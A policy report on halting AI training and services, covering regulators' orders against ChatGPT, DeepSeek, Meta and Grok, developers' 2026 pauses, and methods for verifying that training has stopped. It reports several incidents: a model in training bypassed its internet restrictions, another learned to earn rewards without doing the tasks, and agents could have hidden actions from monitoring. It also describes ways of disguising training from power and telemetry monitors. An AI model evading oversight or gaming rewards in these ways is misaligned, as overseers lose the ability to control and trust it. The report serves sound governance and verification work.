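| South Korea, DeepSeek, February 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | 15 days after the first inquiry | New downloads | App stores; company's report on corrections | After 72 days, with changes to data handling |
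| Indonesia, Grok, January 2026 | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | About a day | Network access to Grok | The ministry controlled the block | After 22 days, on written commitments |
| Malaysia, Grok, January 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | About a day | Network access to Grok | The regulator controlled the block | After 12 days, with added safeguards |

The Italian authority, the Garante, issued its ChatGPT order on 30 March 2023 as an emergency decision signed by its president alone. Ten days earlier, a software fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing prevented children from using it. OpenAI blocked users in Italy the day after the order.

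The order's wording covered all processing of data about people in Italy, which would include training, but OpenAI complied by closing the service to Italian users. OpenAI did not have to delete or retrain the model, which had already been trained on Italians' data and kept running for users elsewhere. People in Italy could also still use Microsoft's Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model. Economists later measured how the ban affected Italian users.

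On 11 April the Garante published its terms for lifting the ban, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. It had until 30 September to introduce stronger age verification. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, months before that last deadline, so the Garante lifted the ban when some measures were complete and others only promised.

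Italy had less influence over DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. On 28 January 2025 the Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what data it collected and whether it trained models on it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient and imposed an immediate ban on 30 January. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could keep it, and the website remained reachable at first. The Garante could fine DeepSeek but would struggle to collect from a company with no European office.

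### Orders aimed at training data

Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, restricted AI training directly. In June 2024, Meta had changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. On 2 July, the ANPD suspended that part of the policy and ordered Meta to stop using personal data for this purpose, including data about people without accounts. Brazilian administrative law allowed the ANPD to act against an imminent risk before hearing from the company. The penalty was 50,000 reais a day (roughly $9,000 at the time), a trivial amount for a company of Meta's size.

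Meta had five working days to submit its amended policy and a signed declaration that it had stopped training on Brazilian posts. The ANPD could read the policy, but it relied on the declaration as evidence that the training had stopped. It did not inspect Meta's servers, and an inspector would probably have struggled to know what to look for, because the computation looks much the same with or without Brazilian posts.

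In mid-July Meta also switched off some generative AI features in Brazil, although the order concerned only training. Anthropic likewise went further than its order required in June 2026, but Meta may also have wanted to show Brazilians what they would lose because of the regulator. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object, and leave out data from children and teenagers. Meta could then train on posts by adults who had not objected.

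In early August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to suspend X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. This was the first use of Section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act, which lets the commission ask the court to suspend processing when people's rights need urgent protection. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September, X made the commitment permanent, and the court struck out the case without deciding whether the training had been lawful.

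X could keep training Grok on other data. The agreement also did not settle what should happen to anything Grok had already learned from the posts. The Austrian privacy group noyb raised that question in complaints to authorities in nine countries, and asked them to use the Article 66 procedure. The Irish request of November 2026 about Grok Bot was similarly narrow.

The Irish authority also asked the European Data Protection Board for general guidance. The board answered in December 2024 that if a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the data concerned or, where a milder measure would not be enough, the model itself. This goes much further than the agreement with X. Erasing the model could hurt a developer more than a pause in training, because it would lose the weights it had paid for. No authority went that far in any of the cases in the table.

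In May 2025 a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on Europeans' public posts. The court refused, finding on a preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest in the data and had given people a way to object. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner then dropped an urgency case he had been preparing.

### Blocks on apps and networks

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission negotiated with DeepSeek, sending its first questions on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and anyone could still use the service in a web browser. The commission advised users not to enter personal information.

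The commission's investigation found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a company in China. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the transferred prompts. By accepting the recommendations, DeepSeek became bound by them as if they were an order, and had 60 days to report on its progress. It also let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and new downloads resumed on 28 April. Italy had issued a tougher order against DeepSeek but got much less cooperation.

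Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children without consent. Indonesia's communications ministry acted on 10 January, and Malaysia's communications regulator followed a day later. Malaysia had already sent two notices to X and its sister company xAI, and concluded that the companies were relying too heavily on users to report abuse. That month the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over the same kind of images, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, but it did not block Grok.

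A network block is the most dependable of these measures against a foreign firm that refuses to obey, because the government gives its order to local internet companies and doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It is also easy to evade. Users could get round the blocks on Grok with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and Grok's replies inside X were harder to block without blocking all of X. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards. After X described its measures in a letter, Indonesia restored access on 1 February but kept the right to block Grok again.

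### What continued during the halts

None of these regulators stopped a whole training run. In the Brazilian and Irish cases, the developers lost the use of particular data but could continue with the rest. A data-protection order would stop an entire run only if the developer could not separate the forbidden data from the other data, or if the authority ordered the developer to start again. Developers that keep good records of their training data are therefore less exposed to a full halt.

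OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek also kept their model weights when regulators blocked their services, and they continued to serve other countries. Blocking DeepSeek's service did not cut off access to its R1 model, because the company had published the weights before either Italy or South Korea intervened. People in both countries could still lawfully run a copy on their own machines or use one hosted by another company. This would also have addressed the regulators' main concern, because users' prompts would no longer have gone to DeepSeek in China.

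That last point limits what we can learn from these cases about dangerous models. The regulators were mostly trying to protect people's data or to stop a particular kind of image, and a partial halt could achieve much of that. An authority that feared a model could design weapons would gain little from removing the model's app from a store, and nothing from deleting one country's posts from the training data.

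## What has to be switched off

Most of the halts so far stopped a service that one company ran on servers it controlled, which is the easiest AI activity to stop. The same model can run on other companies' clouds, on the developer's internal network or on customers' own machines, and an order that stops it in one of these places may not stop it in the others. The table starts with the easiest target, and its times are rough estimates for companies that cooperate.

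| Target | Who can stop it | How quickly | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model on the developer's servers | The developer | Hours | The weights, and whatever users have saved |
| The same model sold through other clouds | The developer and the cloud companies | Hours to a day or two | Any copies of the weights in the clouds' data centres |
| Use inside the company | The developer | Minutes to hours | The weights, and staff who can restart the model |
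| A training run | The developer, or the data-centre operator if the developer refuses | Minutes to hours | Saved weights from which the run can continue |
| Weights held by customers | Each customer | Days to weeks | Any copy or modified version that a customer keeps |
| Published weights | Nobody | Never completely | Every downloaded copy |

A developer can stop internal use and training about as fast as it can stop a public service. Internal use and training come lower in the table because outsiders can't see whether they have stopped.

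### Hosted models and their resellers

To withdraw a hosted model, a provider only has to make its servers refuse requests for it, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

The weights stay in storage, so the provider can bring the model back about as quickly. This suits an order that may last only a few weeks. It does not reduce the risk that somebody will steal the weights or an employee will misuse them. Users also keep the answers they already have, including any attack code, and a rival may have used such answers to train its own model.

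A cloud company that resells a model sometimes just passes its customers' requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can cut everyone off at once. If the cloud company runs its own copy of the weights, it may have to switch that copy off itself. In June, one letter to Anthropic was enough, but its cloud partners were American companies with good reasons to cooperate. A reseller abroad might argue that the order did not bind it, so it would be safer for an order to name the resellers too.

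### Use inside the company

Employees may work with a model well before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes among research (training and testing a model in isolated environments), internal deployment (employees using it for practical work), and release to outsiders. An order to take a model off the market could allow research and internal use to continue.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that, after the Hugging Face breach that month, it had deactivated an unreleased research prototype, encrypted it and removed its researchers' access. Anyone with the key can reverse the encryption, so an authority could ask an outside body to hold the key. Deleting the weights would be final, but investigators might then be unable to study what had gone wrong.

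Internal use matters partly because developers use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for that purpose, and it has postponed the full internal deployment of one model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. A legal halt could impose the longer wait, but it would need an exception for testing, since engineers can't repair a model they aren't allowed to run. That exception would be hard to police because a company could describe much of its ordinary work as testing.

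### Weights outside the developer's control

Some customers run models on their own machines, often because they handle secrets or don't want to depend on a provider. The developer knows who has the weights but may have no technical way to disable them. Some software checks a licence over the internet before it starts, which would let the developer turn it off remotely. Otherwise the developer or the government has to ask each customer to confirm that its copy is gone. Customers may also have fine-tuned the model, and an order should specify whether it covers those versions.

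Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no list of customers. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about 27 minutes. The copy works without contacting the developer, and its owner can modify it, rename it and pass it on.

A government could still order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop offering the model. This would deter casual users and make it harder to serve the model to millions of people, which takes a lot of chips, but it would hardly affect one attacker with a rented server.

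The only reliable time to stop an open-weight model is therefore before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed one in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* attributes the caution to nobody being able to retract weights after release. OpenAI published two open-weight models that August.

Published models also limit what a government gains by halting a closed one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate, from his November essay, that leading American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". This is a usable guide to the lead over open-weight models, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their strongest systems. But it isn't a direct measurement,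 and Amodei had some reason to describe the gap as small, since he was explaining how much a six-week delay could harm Anthropic.

The gap also varies by task, as Anthropic found when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 on the flaws in Amazon's report. Halting a closed model over one worrying ability might therefore delay access to that ability by most of a year, or not at all.

### Stopping a training run

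A training run is one or more jobs that software has assigned to thousands of chips. To stop it, an engineer cancels the jobs. Chips in a large cluster fail fairly often, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a file that records the weights, the training software's settings and how far the run has got. A developer that saves a checkpoint just before stopping loses almost no training progress.

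Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company's engineers saw signs that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. They discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A company under a legal halt could likewise use a checkpoint to resume where it left off, so it would lose much less by complying.

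But a checkpoint also makes a halt easier to evade, because the company could copy the file to a data centre in another country and resume training there. An order to stop a run should therefore specify where the checkpoints have to stay and who may copy them.

Even a company that wants to stop can take longer than it should. In August OpenAI introduced a rule for alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September a model in training got round the restrictions on its internet access. The run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff were confused about whether it should have, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer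 acknowledged the alert. Complying with a first order from outside, with lawyers involved, would probably take longer.

If a developer refuses to stop, the data-centre operator can cut the power, but this would lose any work since the last checkpoint and could interrupt other customers in the same building.

### What counts as training

An order to stop "training" doesn't settle whether the several other activities around the main run must stop too. Evaluation, for instance, tests a model without changing its weights. If an order forbids evaluation, nobody can find out whether the danger has passed. But some evaluations are themselves risky, and the Hugging Face breach began during one.

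Data generation is harder to classify. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing attempts at tasks, before any weights change. A developer barred from changing weights could still produce and score attempts, then train on them once the order ended. The attempts would be somewhat out of date, since they came from an older version of the model, but the developer would have saved some time.

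Fine-tuning usually needs far less computation than pretraining. It can add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard, but developers also use it to repair models. If the June order had banned all training, Anthropic could not have trained the new classifier that helped end the suspension.

Small experiments let researchers test a method with little compute before using it in a large run. Any rule on these experiments has to define "small" with a number. If a developer with 100,000 H100 chips could use only 1% of them during a six-week halt, those 1,000 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each. That is about a quarter of what it takes to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that the smaller runs Anthropic continued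 during its pretraining delay would make up for part of the lost time.

Very different orders could accurately be called a halt on AI training, and the activities an order covers can decide whether it has any effect. Suppose a laboratory has just pretrained a model, is about to start reinforcement learning on it, and plans its next pretraining run in three months. A six-week halt on pretraining would stop nothing. A ban on changing a frontier model's weights would stop the reinforcement learning but allow evaluation, data generation and experiments on small models. Adding evaluation and data generation to the ban would stop most work on the new model, including the tests that might justify lifting the order.

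The most workable order would probably forbid changes to the weights of named models and new pretraining above a stated size. It would list the evaluations and safety repairs that may continue, and cap total computation for everything else. Officials would have to decide about data generation separately, since a rule about weights does not cover it.

### Three days to 10²⁵ operations

A compute threshold creates a timing problem as well. For a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

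100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

A developer that started on a Friday evening would pass 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, by Monday evening.

Clusters of that size are already in use. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Chips faster than the H100 would reach the threshold sooner. The same cluster of H100s would need 29 days to reach the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations.

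Officials who wait for evidence that a training run has passed 10²⁵ operations will usually be too late to prevent it. The order has to arrive before the run starts, or the law has to require advance notice. Developers could give that notice because they plan large runs and reserve chips well ahead. Even the EU's notification rule could be too slow, because a provider that started at once and took the full two weeks allowed for notification could perform nearly five times the threshold number of operations before the Commission heard about it.

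The threshold also has to apply to the total computation used to produce a set of weights. Otherwise a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, save a checkpoint and call the rest of the training a new run.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. These pauses are the best evidence of what a developer can stop without closing its laboratory, but each company chose what to stop and when, and a legal order might not allow that choice.

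After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then checked the other jobs one by one, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

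Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. Some work on Astra also continued because it already met OpenAI's stricter security requirements for the model. Many other Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

An official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the White House knew about the Astra delay because OpenAI had volunteered the information.

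OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some small experimental runs on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra six days later. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives the start and end dates of the two-week pause. The company called the large run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the hold interrupted the run or only postponed it.

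Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. For several weeks, Anthropic paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring the results) for its unreleased models while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. It also suspended cyber evaluations of those models by outside organisations, and briefly its own. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

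In its post that day, Anthropic did not say how many environments it had paused or what share of its computing they normally used, so outsiders can't judge whether the pause slowed the next model by weeks or hardly at all. The pause does show that a developer can halt part of a training programme, which would help an authority that wanted to stop only the most dangerous work.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. After the internet incident, it stopped the affected run and said it would never resume training that model. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to get answers. The pause did not cover less capable models or running the most capable ones without tools. Read literally, the wording might have covered customers' use of Astra with tools, but the company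 later referred to resuming "internal inference", which suggests it meant only its own use.

OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it repaired. Those agents presumably needed tools, so either they ran on less capable models or the company made an exception for security testing.

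The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For about three weeks, people outside the company had no public sign that its most advanced training had resumed.

The length of the pause is uncertain. OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days before 1 October was 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and later decided to pause the rest, which it announced on 25 September. The broader pause may therefore have lasted only about six days.

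In a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said in October they had not verified the fixes.

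## Checking that training has stopped

It is hard to check from outside that training has stopped, because the chips that train a model can also run it for customers. According to Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026), running trained models (inference) is the only other job that training hardware can do. A developer that obeyed an order to stop a training run would probably use the freed chips to answer customers' questions, so one that ignored the order could claim to be doing that.

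Electricity use illustrates the problem. By published estimates, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 chips in 2025 and drew about 300 megawatts (MW):

300 MW ÷ 200,000 = 1.5 kW a chip

100,000 × 1.5 kW = 150 MW

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a slightly lower figure for 100,000 H100 chips, about 130 MW. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

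An inspector who reads 150 MW on the meter can tell that roughly 100,000 chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model, serving customers or both. A reading close to the site's idle level is much more informative, because idle chips aren't training anything.

An order to shut a whole data centre would therefore be fairly easy to check, but not an order to stop training and let the service continue. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose writer says he is not an expert, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for other work.

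| Source of evidence | What it can show | Where it fails | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Unregistered chips; how anyone uses them | Partial records exist; a full register is a proposal |
| Electricity, heat and satellite images | That a large site exists and is busy | Average power looks similar for training and serving | In use for mapping sites; fast power meters are prototypes |
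| Cloud providers' records | Who rented how many chips, and when | Developers with their own data centres | Billing records exist; routine reporting is a proposal |
| Inspectors or embedded evaluators | Job schedules, saved weights and staff accounts | Anything the company keeps from them | Voluntary reviews exist |
| Traffic between chips | Whether chips exchange data as heavily as most training requires | Training that needs little traffic | Prototype |
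| Logs made by the chips | Each chip's pattern of activity | An operator may falsify them | Ordinary readings exist; tamper-proof ones are a proposal |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That the declared work really took place | Work that nobody declared | Prototype |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Secrets that few people know | Available now |

### Early designs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and influential system with three parts. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chips' memory, and an inspector could collect the snapshot later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would monitor chip supplies so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

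Shavit designed the system to enforce rules on large training runs, but it would also work for a halt. If two snapshots from the same chips contained different versions of a model's weights, the inspector would have reason to suspect that training had continued between them. The design did not apply to consumer devices, and it kept models and data confidential. It depended on chip makers adding the necessary software.

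Later proposals relied less on any single device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, sets out six layers of verification. Some are inside the chips, some use separate equipment, and some depend on people. An operator who defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also published a long report that year, *Verification for International AI Governance*, with contributors from more than 20 institutions.

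Most of this work was still at the design stage. In 2026 several research teams began testing whether they could recognise training that the operator was trying to disguise.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can only check sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million (about 78%) of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace all but roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million. The largest hidden cluster would then have at most about a million chips, and only if someone gathered all the missing chips in one place.

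An official register would replace such estimates with a list that inspectors could check. Owners would have to report when they resold or moved chips. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), researchers are still working out how to register AI chips and confirm their locations. Even a perfect register would not show what the chips were being used for.

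Satellites help because a large data centre is hard to build unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as one independent check among several. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat from a working site, and electricity companies know who their largest customers are.

A smaller site stands out much less. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. At 1.5 kW a chip, 10 MW can power about 6,700 chips, so a cluster of that size would be hard to tell apart from hundreds of ordinary data centres. It could also be almost anywhere, because training a model, unlike running a chatbot, doesn't need to happen near users.

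*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide. Investigators still could not completely rule out a hidden site of that size, let alone one a tenth as large.

Hidden sites are a minor worry for a short order against one well-known developer, but a serious one for a treaty meant to last for years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it would get about halfway in a two-week halt. It would reach 10²⁶ operations in nine or ten months.

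### The rhythm of a training run

Rapid measurements of a cluster's power draw might distinguish training from serving, but its average power cannot. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange their results, usually about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls with each cycle. A cluster serving customers normally has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

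In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre with a power meter outside the operator's control. Their software looked for training's rhythm in the power readings and followed it as it sped up or slowed down. With at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings. Its false-alarm rate was 1% when the data centre was doing the serving work it had declared.

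They then tested eight kinds of disguise, and only one could often defeat the software. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the software still caught 87% of those runs over a full day. When the researchers tried the disguise on a small real model, training to the same standard took 93% more computation, so a cheat would get only about half as much useful training from each chip.

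These results are encouraging, but the power readings were simulated, and nobody has tested the method on a full data centre. Permitted work, such as a large batch of evaluations, can also draw power in a steady rhythm, so an alarm would justify an inspection but would not prove a violation. Some data centres may also install equipment that smooths their power draw to help the electricity grid, so the meter would have to sit between that equipment and the chips.

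Tests on real chips have used sensors much closer to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on.

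Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested detection software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. The software caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the moment when the weights change raised that rate to at least 98%. An inspector would need physical access to use such a sensor, and probably a permanent presence on the site.

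Both of these methods depend on knowing what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a chip doing permitted work and had software flag anything different. The software caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among ordinary inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the alarm typically came after three seconds.

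The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is a low rate for one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights.

The original recording is another weak point. If it leaves out some permitted work, the software raises false alarms about that work, which the inspector can notice. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the software may classify later training as normal and raise no alarm, so the inspector has to supervise the recording closely. Testing the monitor with known training exposes only some of these failures.

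Even a method that can detect training may not show how much took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. They calculated that the total energy use of Nvidia A100 chips could, in the worst case, leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. A schedule they actually ran hid at least 41%.

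The limit on hidden work became much tighter when the inspector could also repeat the declared work under known conditions and restrict how the operator ran the chips. In the most restrictive case, the limit fell to about 6%.

### Logs, network links and repeated work

Nvidia's data-centre chips already report their temperature, power draw, memory use and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their software separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. On the most difficult disguised workloads, accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

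This method needs no new sensors and doesn't expose the weights or training data. A cloud provider could use it on customers who rent its machines, since they don't control how the machines report their readings. A developer with its own data centre could send a regulator false figures because it controls the reporting. Tamper-proof reporting would solve this, but Kimpson and colleagues note that the necessary secure firmware does not yet exist. In the most ambitious version, chips could prove that they had not performed a forbidden operation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this version as still at an early design stage.

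An inspector could also measure the traffic between chips. Most large training runs require the chips to exchange huge updates to the weights, whereas a model that serves customers mainly sends and receives text. The inspector could instead limit this traffic so that large training runs became impractically slow. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a basic version of such a limit, which MIRI's technical governance team built and ran on real hardware.

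*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that inspectors could later repeat some of the work on separate machines and see whether the answers matched. The proposal does not cover the search for secret communication equipment, which would need physical inspections.

Repeating declared work is the most precise way to check it. The developer records each piece of work as it happens and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would change if anyone edited the record. The inspector then picks some pieces at random, repeats the computation on a trusted machine and compares the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to inference and fine-tuning by dividing the computation into blocks, so that a customer needs to check only a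 few of them.

Random selection makes this efficient. If 1% of the records are false, an inspector who checks 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

But a developer could record all its inference honestly and omit its training, and no amount of sampling would reveal the omission. The inspector also needs to know how many chips there are and whether the declared work accounts for all their time. For that reason, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, another MIRI proposal, combines random samples with physical monitoring, isolated networks and memory wiping.

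A cryptographic proof could eventually replace some of this repeated work. Anthropic and several partners have built FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), producing the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as normal operation, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. A provider that proved one reply in every thousand would therefore need about 7% more computing. Such proofs would confirm that the declared inference was genuine, but would not show what the provider's other chips were doing.

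### Company records and people inside

Cloud companies know which customers rent their chips, how many they use and for how long. These records could show whether a developer had given up its training cluster during a halt. An executive order also required US developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government from October 2023 until President Trump's administration rescinded it in January 2025.

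A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep such records. If a developer uses several providers, each holds only some of the records, so a regulator would have to combine them. Some providers also have a financial interest in the result, as Amazon does through its investment in Anthropic.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log all its chip-hours by purpose and publish a summary. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly used 6% of them for training during a two-week halt, it could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is too few to pretrain a frontier model but more than enough for useful fine-tuning.

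An inspector inside the company can get more direct evidence than any sensor. With the right access, they could read the schedule that assigns jobs to chips, check the dates on saved checkpoints, and ask engineers what they had been working on. When OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, the public did not find out for about three weeks. An evaluator inside the company could have known that day, but might not have been able to publish it.

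Anthropic has promised to host such embedded evaluators from outside organisations. In late September it also joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a voluntary White House pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that this work has no uniform rules. The companies have much more power than the evaluators, who may also have conflicts of interest.

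A review METR published in November gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would have been hard to establish from outside.

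The review was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised, and it measured the pace of progress rather than compliance with a halt. Anthropic also removed a lot from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

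An inspector with legal powers would be in a stronger position than one the company had invited, because the company could not withdraw access if the findings were awkward. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to verify that a company had carried out a shutdown order, but the US has no such requirement now. Brazil's data-protection authority relied on a signed declaration when it stopped Meta from training on Brazilian posts.

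Whistleblowers could reveal training that a company was hiding from inspectors. A large run needs engineers, data-centre staff and managers, any of whom might object to breaking the law. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers, interviews and other human sources could be in use within a year, much sooner than most new hardware. These sources cost little, but an authority cannot rely on them, because employees may fear for their jobs or shares, or may not know that a run is illegal. The absence of a complaint is therefore only weak evidence that training has stopped.

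### Why repeated inspections are weaker than they look

Suppose one random inspection has a 10% chance of finding a violation. If the inspections are independent, 22 of them have about a 90% chance of finding it at least once:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

Carrying out 22 inspections during a two-week halt would require about three every two days. One inspection a day would give a 77% chance of detection, compared with 19% for one a week.

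Real inspections are not independent, because inspectors often use the same methods at the same sites and miss the same things each time. Suppose that each inspection has a 20% chance of finding half of all violations, taken individually, and no chance of finding the other half. The average chance of finding a violation at the first inspection is still 10%. But after 22 inspections the chance is just under 50%, and more inspections cannot raise it above 50%.

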